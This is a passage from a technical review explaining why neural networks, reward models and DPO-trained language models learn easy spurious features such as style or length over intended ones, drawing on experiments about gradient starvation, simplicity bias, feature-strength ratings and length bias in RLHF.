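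The formula for the first update still holds for larger scores, since every score difference is zero then. The condition for a spurious weight also holds in a modified form, which uses a model fitted with only the intended features. This form averages the spurious difference over all pairs, weighting each pair by the probability that the fitted model gives to the wrong outcome. If the weighted average isn't zero, adding the spurious feature lowers the loss, so the feature receives weight. The pairs that the intended features fail to explain therefore have the most influence on whether adding a spurious feature lowers the loss.

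The assumption of a fixed feature map is harder to replace. In the theory, training changes only the weights on existing features, but training a neural network can also change the features themselves. Thornley and colleagues give two reasons why the theory may still be roughly right for light fine-tuning of language models. First, some evidence suggests that these models often represent a feature as a direction in their internal state, so changing its weight is a meaningful operation. Second, changing the weight on an existing feature is plausibly an easier way to reduce the loss than rebuilding the model's representations. They acknowledge that training could instead change the model's beliefs or the way it represents a feature.

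If the feature map isn't fixed, the two-channel formula no longer predicts the size or sign of a spurious weight. The split between estimation and shift still applies if training reliably approaches a single solution as the amount of data grows, because the split only requires comparing that solution with the best one for deployment. A nonlinear network may have many solutions that fit the training pairs equally well, and the one it reaches can depend on which features it learned first.

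## Why gradient descent learns easy features first

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce the loss. It learns some features in far fewer steps than others, even when they are equally useful. Once a network predicts the labels well from an easy feature, it gets little further signal to learn a harder one. It may still learn the harder feature by the end of training, but in some experiments it never does.

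### Learning speed in a linear model

Suppose a linear model predicts a number from two uncorrelated features that matter equally. They differ only in scale, with the easy feature varying four times as much in the input as the hard one. Under squared loss, the gradient on the easy feature's weight is four times as large, and each unit change in that weight changes the prediction four times as much. The model therefore learns the easy feature 16 times as fast.

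After training for time t, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ηs²t) of a feature's effect, where s is the feature's scale and η is the learning rate. If the easy feature's scale is four times the hard one's, the model has learned only about 17% of the hard feature's effect by the time it has learned 95% of the easy one's.

Both fractions eventually reach 100%, and the finished model relies on the two features equally. In this case, learning one feature first matters only if training stops early.

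The outcome is different if the features are redundant. Suppose both always point to the correct label and their weights start at zero. Each step then raises the two weights in the ratio 4 to 1, so their contributions to the score grow in the ratio 16 to 1. Training stops making progress once the total score is right, and by then the easy feature supplies 94% of it. If the features disagree on a new example, the model follows the easy one. More training on the same data would not change this, because no error is left for the hard feature to reduce.

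### Gradient starvation

Reward models and DPO use the logistic loss, which makes features interfere with each other even when they are uncorrelated. Each preference pair's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome, which starts at 0.5. Once an easy feature gives the chosen response a 3-point lead, this probability is about 0.05, so the pair contributes only a tenth as much to learning any other feature as it did at first. With a 5-point lead, it contributes just over 1% as much.

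*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gave a formal definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features overlap slightly and one is stronger. The proof concerns the end of training, so it covers how much the model relies on each feature as well as how fast it learns them. However, it assumes that training barely changes the network's internal features.

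Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation all failed to bring back the curve.

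One experiment used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that a network must classify as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are wrong. The digit's colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% on the test images.

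This shows that the network relied heavily on colour, but it isn't good evidence that starvation was the cause. Because of the wrong labels, the digit's shape predicts only 75% of the training labels, fewer than colour does, so even an ideal learner would have followed colour.

The researchers' attempt to prevent starvation is more informative. They added a penalty on large outputs, which stops the model from becoming so confident that the gradient fades. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. On images with the digit removed, the penalised network still followed colour as consistently as the ordinary one, so it had learned both features. (The researchers tuned the penalty on the test images, as is usual for this dataset, so the gain may be smaller in practice.)

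Starvation can also be useful. If the easy feature remains reliable after training, leaving weaker features unlearned may protect the network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn to follow the arrows. This is harmless in itself, but nothing in training then pushes the network to learn chess from the positions, even though the book contains all the information needed to do so.

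### Simple features against more predictive ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the preference for simple features can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. Their simple feature needed one threshold to separate the two classes. In their complex features, the classes alternated in five or seven bands, so a network needed four or six thresholds.

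When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling the values of all the complex features among the examples did not change the predictions, while shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex ones.

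Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Several standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

In these tests the simple feature predicted the label at least as well as the others. The researchers then made it correct only 95% of the time and kept the seven-band features perfect. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was higher, between 98% and almost 100%, so they had probably memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the seven-band features that predicted them correctly.

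Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a less extreme version of the same trade-off. The hard feature in their experiment matched the label 90% of the time, but the network had to combine several inputs nonlinearly to extract it. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but it already relied more on the easy one when that feature matched the label 80% of the time.

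They also found that they could predict such preferences from an untrained image network. A simple linear classifier could read an object's colour from the network's internal state more accurately than its shape, and its shape more accurately than its texture. After training, the network represented colour better than shape when both predicted the label equally well, and shape better than texture under the same condition. In some cases the other feature became harder to read than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

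All of these experiments used artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that features have no general and rigorous definition, so researchers have used datasets where features are easy to define. Correctness in a long answer is much harder to isolate than a digit in the top half of an image.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

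In ordinary data, an easy feature may also predict the label better than a harder one, as colour did in Colored MNIST. Hermann and colleagues criticise Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of feature strength for mixing how easy a feature is with how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues control the two separately in their experiments.

Each example in the artificial data has a label and two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the potential shortcut. Each value comes from a bell curve centred on one side of zero for one class and on the other side for the other class. The distance between the centres sets the feature's predictivity. To set its availability, the researchers multiply the hidden value by an amplification factor before placing it along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input. The network receives only the sum of the two amplified features. Amplification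 makes a feature more prominent without making it more predictive of the label.

Reliance is measured by having the trained network classify 900 points that evenly cover the possible combinations of the two hidden values. It is the agreement between the network's decisions and the shortcut, minus the agreement between those decisions and the core feature. A network that uses only the shortcut has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the ideal classifier's.

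In the main comparison, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. The ideal classifier then gives the shortcut about 0.4 times as much weight as the core feature, however much either is amplified. When the shortcut was 64 times as available as the core feature, an eight-layer network relied on it more than the ideal classifier did. With a large enough difference in availability, networks could prefer a less predictive feature to a more predictive one. When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks preferred the more available one.

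Deeper networks developed a larger bias from the same data. Networks without nonlinear activation functions had relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to create a bias. When Hermann and colleagues made the core feature harder to extract by passing it through several random nonlinear layers, networks preferred the shortcut even though the two features had the same amplification.

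These networks used squared loss, so the fading gradient of the logistic loss can't have caused their bias. Both effects could influence a reward model trained with the logistic loss.

The bias also appeared in images with differences smaller than 64-fold. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours gave the values of the shortcut and the core feature. They varied the circle's relative size and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the images. When the two shapes were equally predictive, the bias grew with the circle's relative size. At a size ratio of 4, the network favoured the circle even when it was less predictive.

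In photographs of birds, networks also relied on the background more than its predictivity justified. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the networks rely more on the birds. The last two changes may also remove information that distinguishes one background from another, so they test availability less cleanly than the circles did. None of these experiments used text, but they suggest that a feature visible throughout a response, such as formatting, may have an advantage over a single mistaken step.

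### Explanations from the network's kernel

A very wide network can train with only tiny changes to its internal features. It then behaves like a linear model with a fixed set of features, and its neural tangent kernel describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently of one another under squared loss. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the remaining error in each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. This is the formula from the linear example above, with λ in place of the squared scale. In this setting, an easy feature is one that lines up with the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues.

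Hermann and colleagues used this framework to explain why nonlinear networks have a shortcut bias and linear ones do not. They analyzed how rescaling one feature changes a two-layer network's prediction. In their analysis, a linear network has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue, so rescaling a feature changes the size of the prediction but not its shape, and the prediction is no more sensitive to one feature than to the other. A ReLU network has two such eigenfunctions, and rescaling changes the balance between them.

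The ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. If the features are equally predictive, that is always the more available feature. If the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the network would be more sensitive to the shortcut once its amplification exceeded about 1.24 times the core feature's. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size, so the bias near this ratio might be too small to notice. It also assumes that the examples in each class are almost identical and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler polynomial.

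The linear half of the argument is less convincing, because the theorem's measure of sensitivity misses some of the effect of availability. In the linear network's single eigenfunction, each hidden value has a weight proportional to the square of its amplification. A more available feature therefore still dominates, as in the redundant example at the start of this section. The experiments found little bias in linear networks, probably because their examples varied considerably within each class, so the two features were not redundant. The best linear solution was then unique and did not depend on amplification, and training had time to approach it.

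Lim and colleagues studied linear networks trained on data in which most examples contain a shortcut. Suppose that the 90% of examples with the shortcut lie around one point and the other 10% lie around another, with both points at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. If the variance around each point is 0.25 in every direction, the eigenvalues are 1.15 and 0.35, so the network learns the direction of the larger group about three times as fast. After training, that direction also has the larger weight, 0.78 against 0.29. If the examples in each group were identical, both weights would be 1.

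This result is consistent with the finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because the two papers measure different things. The best linear fit to the data has weights of 0.78 and 0.29. Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance of an ideal linear classifier, so they would not count the difference between these weights as bias. The difference can still cause errors if the minority group becomes more common after training.

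Lim and colleagues also studied Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, the relative weights of a logistic-loss model approach those of a model trained with squared loss, and these weights still favour the larger group. Preventing starvation therefore doesn't remove every cause of a shortcut.

Faster learning doesn't always lead to a larger final weight. Lim and colleagues note that moving a group further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower the weight that the finished model needs. In their tests with a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels lined up better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the correct labels did, for photographs of both birds and faces. The network's predictions also matched the shortcut labels more closely, partly because the researchers had chosen those labels by inspecting its predictions.

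### A shortcut in text-like data

Chiang (2021) studied a simple classification task that resembles text in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*. Each input consists of one token and its context. The context always determines the correct label, but the token only partly predicts it. Chiang trained linear networks on this task and counted the steps until they classified every possible input correctly, averaging over 25 runs.

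| Number of contexts | Predictivity of the token | One layer | Two layers | Two layers, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 306 | 141 | 118 |
| 50 | 96% | 3,680 | 691 | 614 |
| 500 | 50% | 576 | 392 | 407 |
| 500 | 96% | 11,127 | 1,953 | 857 |

A token with 96% predictivity made the one-layer network 12 to 19 times slower to learn than an uninformative token did. For much of the extra time, the network was only as accurate as it could be by using the token alone. With more contexts, each one appears less often in training, so the network takes even longer to learn them.

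The networks eventually learned to use the context, unlike those of Shah and colleagues. But in the two-layer networks without pretraining, the token's average weight was still larger than the context's when the networks reached perfect accuracy.

Pretraining reduced the delay. In the last column, the network first learned to predict the hidden token from its context, a small version of masked language modelling. This cut the training time by more than half with 500 contexts and a highly predictive token, although the results varied widely between runs. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, so results from networks trained from scratch may overstate how slowly a reward model learns a hard feature. Chiang found that pretraining makes models more robust to individual spurious words. The same may not be true of length and tone, which are properties of a whole response.

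### Learning speed in DPO

The most direct evidence on preference training comes from *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024). Im and Li used DPO to teach language models to endorse statements that fit a persona and reject statements that don't. For agreeableness, for example, the model should accept a statement about treating others kindly and reject one about enjoying confrontation. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The model answers whether it would say each statement, so the two responses in each preference pair are "Yes" and "No".

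Im and Li measure how easy a behaviour is to learn by its distinguishability. They average the model's final internal states for the statements it should endorse, do the same for the statements it should reject, and measure the distance between the two averages. Like the product of amplification and class separation in the kernel analysis, this distance reflects both availability and predictivity. It can be large because the model represents the difference strongly or because the difference is very consistent.

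The first theorem applies when training changes only the model's output layer. It shows that the distance the weights can move in a given number of steps has an upper limit proportional to distinguishability. This limit alone doesn't prove that more distinguishable behaviours are learned faster, but a second theorem gives a minimum rate. If the statements of each kind are similar enough to one another, the model's decision boundary approaches a near-optimal direction at a rate at least proportional to distinguishability. This guarantee holds only for a limited number of steps.

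Im and Li's experiments were consistent with the theory. When they trained Llama-2-7B on five behaviours, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones. The order was similar when they trained all of the model's weights for one pass over the data, and when they repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, another open model. But the behaviours also differed in subject and wording, so distinguishability may not be the only reason for the differences in speed.

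Im and Li then considered a model that learns several behaviours at once. The first DPO update follows the average of their mean differences, so behaviours with larger differences influence it more. If one behaviour's difference is three times as large as another's and perpendicular to it, the first update improves that behaviour nine times as much, which is the same square law as in the linear example. If the differences point in opposite directions, the first update makes the model worse at the behaviour with the smaller difference. In the experiments, the gap between two behaviours' losses was large when the theory predicted a large gap and small when it predicted a small one.

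Distinguishability can also change during training. After DPO, the statements to endorse and the statements to reject were further apart in the model's internal state. When Im and Li reversed the labels and trained again, the loss fell faster for a model that had already been through DPO than for the original model. Both models were trained on the same behaviours, so differences in subject or wording are an unlikely explanation. However, the first round of DPO changed more than distinguishability, and those other changes could also explain the faster fall.

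Im and Li's results are about learning speed and do not show that the models used a shortcut. Each behaviour had its own statements and labels, so a model could not fit the labels for one behaviour by learning another. In ordinary preference data, length and correctness can both explain why the same response won, so a model could keep relying on whichever it learns faster. Im and Li also used short statements and single-word responses, so their results do not show how distinguishable length and correctness are in full answers.

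Moreover, the researchers intended to teach every behaviour in these experiments, so the feature the model learned first was always an intended one. A reward model can also learn an intended feature first. For example, its designers may want it to favour answers in the user's language, and that feature may be easy to detect.

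## Which of two competing features a language model follows

When two features of a text always occur together in the training data, the labels do not determine which one a model will learn. Researchers can find out which it learned by testing it on texts that have only one of the two features. In experiments, language models tend to follow the same features over most others, so it is fairly predictable which feature a model will follow in a new pair.

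### Earlier experiments with pretrained models

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a fine-tuned model's use of a feature depends on extractability and evidence. Extractability is how easily a classifier can read the feature from the model's internal state after pretraining, which is one way to measure what Hermann and colleagues call availability. Evidence means training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without the intended one.

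In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt contained an intended feature and negative text if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. When the two features always occurred together in training, the trained model earned more reward on test prompts where the features conflicted in tasks whose intended feature was relatively easy to extract.

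Cruz and colleagues then added training prompts that contained only the spurious feature. When the intended feature was very easy to extract, the policy learned to handle such prompts without seeing any in training. In three harder tasks, these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data. The experiments covered only a few pairs of features, so they could not show whether a model that follows one feature over another would also follow it over other features.

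### Setting 37 features against each other

A larger study from 2026 addressed this question. A human designed the experiments, and AI systems carried out most of the work, partly through an automated research scaffold from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. (A scaffold is software that lets a language model carry out a long series of tasks.)

Each contest used two features, both with two possible values. In the study's main example, the features were language (Spanish or English) and whether the text was code or prose. The author trained a classifier to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on English code and Spanish prose.

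| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, label X | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, label Y |

If the classifier labels Spanish prose X and English code Y, it has learned to identify the language. The opposite labels would mean that it has learned to tell code from prose. In this case, the classifier followed the language.

The 37 features included surface properties such as capital letters, aspects of style such as hedging, and types of content such as harmful advice. Some were artificial triggers, such as the word "walnut" inserted once into a passage. For 663 of the 666 possible pairs, a text could have both features, either one alone, or neither. Each of these pairs gave two contests, for a total of 1,326. With Spanish and code, for example, one classifier was trained to tell Spanish code from English prose, and another to tell English code from Spanish prose.

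Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right features. A program added the mechanical features, such as the planted words.

The author compared two kinds of classifier based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The first was a fine-tuned model, which was given a passage and output X or Y. Training adjusted all of its weights. The second was a linear probe, which left the language model unchanged. It averaged the model's internal state over all the tokens in a passage and used a weighted sum of the resulting numbers to separate the classes. The fine-tuning results are more relevant to reward models, because training a reward model usually changes the language model's own weights. A probe is closer to a reward model that trains only a final layer, although that layer normally uses the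 state at the end of the text instead of an average.

### A rating for each feature

Each result is a margin in log-odds. For Spanish prose, the margin is log(P(X)/P(Y)), where X is the answer based on language and Y is the answer based on whether the text is code or prose. For English code, the labels swap, so the margin is log(P(Y)/P(X)). The overall margin is the average over the two test groups. It is positive if the classifier follows the language and negative if it follows the other feature.

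The unit is the nat, a log-odds of 1 in natural logarithms. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a margin of 5 nats means odds of about 150 to 1. Score gaps in the Bradley-Terry formula use the same unit.

Feature strength is a rating for each feature, chosen so that the difference between two ratings comes as close as possible to the margin of their contest:

margin(A against B) ≈ strength(A) − strength(B)

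If A has a strength of 9 and B a strength of 4, the classifier should favor A over B by about 5 nats. As with reward scores, adding the same number to every strength changes nothing. The author compares the strengths to Elo ratings in chess.

To test the ratings, the author left out one pair at a time, refitted the ratings to the remaining pairs, and predicted the result for the omitted pair. The table includes R-squared, the share of the variation in margins that the predictions account for.

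| | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared on held-out pairs | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winner predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Coin flips would give 50% in the second row and at most 75% in the third, so one number per feature accounts for most of the results of hundreds of contests. However, the features in each held-out pair already had ratings from many other contests. The ratings can predict the result of a new pairing of known features, but a new feature would need some contests of its own first.

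The paper also looked for simpler explanations. Differences in length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner at or close to chance. A method based only on which words occurred did better, at about 0.67, which is unsurprising because Spanish and English have different vocabularies.

### Why a probe follows the larger activation difference

A short calculation explains why ratings work for the linear probe. Suppose each feature shifts a passage's average internal state in a fixed direction, so that Spanish adds ½u to a baseline and English subtracts ½u, while code adds ½v and prose subtracts ½v. Then u is the activation difference for language, which is the average state of Spanish passages minus that of English passages when both groups contain equal shares of code and prose.

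In training, Spanish code lies at ½u + ½v from the baseline and English prose at −½u − ½v. The two classes differ by u + v. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights approximately uses this difference as its own weights. Spanish prose lies at ½u − ½v, so its score is

(u + v)·(½u − ½v) = ½(|u|² − |v|²)

The terms that contain both u and v cancel, even if the two directions overlap, so the score is a difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature, as feature strength requires. A positive score puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code, so the probe follows the language whenever u is longer than v. If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score is (3² − 2²)/2 = 2.5. The squared lengths also match the earlier example of gradient descent on redundant features.

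Training on the opposite combinations gives the probe the weights u − v, and the probe still follows the language by the same margin. The orientation should therefore make no difference to a probe, and in the experiments it rarely did.

Real activations only roughly satisfy these assumptions, because the effects of two features may not be additive. Even so, activation differences predicted the probe's ratings well, including for unusual features such as random strings.

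Activation differences predicted the fine-tuning ratings less well. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.63 when the differences were averaged over the passage and 0.85 when they were measured at the final token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Planted words and strings were much stronger in fine-tuning than their average activation differences would predict. The author could not establish why, but suspects that a fine-tuned model can use attention to pick out a cue that occurs only once, while averaging over the passage would dilute it.

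A similar problem occurs with probes on real text. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a probe to identify people's professions from biographies where gender perfectly predicted profession. The probe was 63% accurate on biographies without this correlation, while a probe trained on biographies without the correlation was 93% accurate.

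### Strong and weak features

Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits) were among the strongest features. Both are visible throughout a passage. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If the dishonest answers in the training data always shared some aspect of style, a classifier meant to detect dishonesty could therefore learn that style instead, and so could a reward model meant to favour honesty.

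A model with 1.7 billion parameters may often fail to recognise a false claim, so the contests for the safety-related features were repeated with the larger Qwen3.6-27B. All of these features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most and could compete with more of the other features, while the rest mostly stayed near the bottom.

More knowledge may not be enough to make a feature strong. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied when models can build on facts they already know. For example, they replaced each continent with an arbitrary animal and taught a model the animals for some places without explaining the rule. A model that learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich, since both are in Europe.

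Across eleven models and 70 such relations, success depended strongly on how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, among other things. These results make it plausible that a model could recognise a lie when asked and still not use that knowledge when learning a new classification. They don't show which of two competing features a model would follow, because no second feature competed with the relation in these tests.

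How the features were defined may also have contributed to the ranking. A passage counted as deceptive if it contained at least one clearly false claim, whereas leetspeak changed the spelling throughout. Deception is harder for a language model to label correctly than spelling, and wrong labels would make deception a less reliable predictor of the class.

### Reward models, DPO and other language models

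The ranking was similar in other language models. The author ran 100 of the contests on two larger Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and OLMo-2-7B. The probe rankings correlated with the original one at 0.98 to 0.99, and the fine-tuning rankings at 0.82 to 0.92.

The author also trained a reward model on preferences in which quality varied together with style. The reward model followed the same style feature that won in classification. This is the study's most direct evidence about reward models, but it comes from an earlier set of 21 features, and the author reports it only in general terms, without the number of contests or an error rate.

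In a separate check using all 37 features, the model gave a single number, as a reward model does, instead of choosing a label. It followed largely the same features, which shows that the type of output makes little difference. However, the model learned from labels for individual passages, so the check does not cover training on comparisons.

The DPO test used the earlier 21 features to check whether a policy's behaviour would depend on the same feature as a classifier's answers. The author taught models to behave differently on two kinds of passage, for example by being cheerful on one and gloomy on the other. A judge then assessed which feature the behaviour followed when the two conflicted. On a scale from −1 (always the classifier's losing feature) to +1 (always its winning feature), DPO scored +0.80, which means the behaviour followed the winning feature about 90% of the time. Ordinary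 supervised fine-tuning scored +0.81. The comparison included only pairs with a clear difference in strength, so it provides little evidence about features of similar strength.

These checks suggest that the ranking is useful for deciding which shortcuts to look for in a reward model. They don't show how much weight a reward model would give a shortcut when trained on ordinary preference data, where the features are only partly correlated.

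### Ways to change the winner

In one test, the prompt used during fine-tuning named the intended feature, for example by instructing the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contained and to ignore everything else. Compared with a neutral prompt of the same form, this moved the classifier towards the named feature in a large majority of contests, including most of those the feature had been losing. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, perhaps because they had little room to improve. At 27 billion parameters, the method worked even when lying was the intended feature.

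The same instruction had almost no effect on the linear probe, although the model read the instruction before the passage. Naming a feature seems to change how the model answers while leaving its representation of the passage nearly the same.

Earlier work used instructions in similar ways. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), Si, Friedman and colleagues gave models prompts with examples that fitted two features equally well, and found that simple explanations could steer the models towards one of them. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) introduced a training method that uses instructions to specify which features a model should focus on and which it should ignore.

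Making the weaker feature more intense had a smaller effect. To intensify lying, the author used passages in which every sentence was absurdly false, such as one claiming that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. A classifier trained to tell emotional false passages from unemotional truthful ones still labeled this unemotional false passage "not emotional", by a margin of 5.6 nats.

Across all features, higher intensity shifted fine-tuned classifiers by an average of 3.7 nats. This was enough to reverse 58% of the near ties but not the decisive contests, which had margins of 10 to 30 nats. The probe shifted by an average of 0.22 nats, and only one of 663 contests changed winner.

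Adding counterexamples labelled according to the weaker feature reduces the correlation between the two features. In the language example, these would be Spanish prose with the label for prose and English code with the label for code. The author found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data.

This finding does not contradict the equilibrium formula from Moya and colleagues, which depends only on averages and therefore on shares, because that formula assumes small score differences and the margins here were often large. A likely explanation for the finding is that the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks as the model fits an example better. Once the model has fitted the ordinary examples, adding more of them changes little, and most of the gradient comes from the counterexamples it still gets wrong.

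The author also trained classifiers on three of the four combinations. For example, a developer who wants to detect code could add Spanish prose with the same label as English prose, leaving only English code for the test. Adding the third combination moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, typically by 10 to 20 nats, and 69% of the classifiers then labelled the fourth combination correctly. The method consistently failed when the shortcut was more than about 12.7 nats stronger than the intended feature. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The method also had almost no effect when the shortcut was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak.

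Training on three of the four combinations of two features still leaves the rule ambiguous. If the training data has no English code, "label X if the text is code" and "label X if the text is code and in Spanish" both fit every example, and they disagree only about English code. Cruz and colleagues found something similar when they trained on every combination except the intended feature alone. In most of their tasks, the policy learned to ignore the spurious feature when it occurred alone but still failed to respond to the intended feature alone. Including examples of all four combinations would remove the ambiguity, though examples of the rarest one may be hard to find. Thornley and colleagues propose training on ties as another way to break a correlation.

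### Where the ratings fail

For some pairs of features, which one a classifier learns depends on how their values are combined. Classifiers trained to tell confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but those trained to tell confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Similar reversals occurred between sycophancy and hedging, and between sycophancy and remarks in parentheses. A single rating for each feature can't represent these reversals, because the difference between two ratings is the same for both combinations. Reversals were more common when the two features were correlated in the model's activations, but many correlated pairs did not reverse, and the author found no reliable way to predict which ones would.

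Ratings are also less useful when two features are almost equally strong. In about 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs, the model gave the same label to nearly every passage and so used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed.

The ranking holds only partly when there are more than two features. In an extension of the design to six correlated features and six classes, the results for probes and fine-tuning agreed less well, and the extent of the disagreement depended on which of the model's layers the probe read. This is a serious limitation for applying the ratings to reward models, because preference data contain many features at once.

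Features are also less strongly correlated in real preference data than in the study's synthetic passages. In the main contests, the two features always occurred together in training, so the model saw no counterexamples. On Chatbot Arena, lists are only somewhat more common in winning answers than in losing ones, so a large dataset of these votes contains many pairs in which the answer with a list lost. If the number of counterexamples matters more than their share, these pairs could weaken the shortcut considerably. However, they are less informative than the study's counterexamples because raters make mistakes and the two answers differ in many other ways.

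The author is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong. AI systems wrote much of the code, and nobody reviewed it in detail, although spot checks reproduced the main figures. The author is most concerned about the process that generated the passages, which was also only spot-checked.

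## Length bias followed from the data to the policy

Response length is easy to count, so researchers can measure it in the preference data, the reward model's scores and the policy's outputs. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did all three with Llama-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters. Its results describe RLHF as practised on small models in 2023, and later reward models behave differently in some respects.

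The experiments used three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to general questions, labelled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the chosen one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs in which a language model wrote both responses. The rejected response came from a prompt with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful.

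### From a slight imbalance to a strong correlation

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues scored eight outputs for each prompt, calculated the correlation between score and length, and averaged the correlations over prompts. Because each correlation is calculated within one prompt, it can't result from some questions needing longer answers than others.

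A rule with 55.7% accuracy can lead to a correlation of 0.72 because noisy labels pull the accuracy of any rule towards 50%, while a correlation doesn't depend on how large the score differences are. For example, a reward model might learn only a tiny bonus for each extra word. If the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a lead of only about 0.23 points. The correlation between this model's scores and length would still be 1, because nothing else affects the score.

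The correlation therefore depends largely on what else the model has learned. A linear relationship with length accounts for about 52% of the variation in scores for WebGPT, 30% for Stack and 45% for RLCD (the square of each correlation). The WebGPT reward model was only 6 percentage points more accurate than the length rule, so it had probably learned little else that could affect its scores. The eight outputs for a prompt may also have differed more in length than in quality, which would raise the correlation further.

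### Confident predictions follow length

To find out which pairs the models had learned from, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five passes over the data and tracked the models' confidence on every training pair. Confidence is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, so it is negative when the model ranks the pair wrongly. They averaged each pair's confidence over the second to fifth passes, leaving out the first because it was too noisy. They then grouped pairs with similar averages and calculated how often the longer response was chosen in each group.

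Most pairs had an average close to zero, so the models never learned to rank them with any confidence. The chosen response was usually the longer one in pairs that the models ranked correctly with high confidence, and overwhelmingly the shorter one in pairs that they ranked wrongly with high confidence. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT.

The confident mistakes are more useful evidence than the correct rankings, where length and quality may both favour the same response. In these mistakes, the model had been trained on the correct label several times and still gave the longer response a much higher score. The score might have depended on something that accompanies length, such as the amount of detail, but it did not depend on whatever had decided the label.

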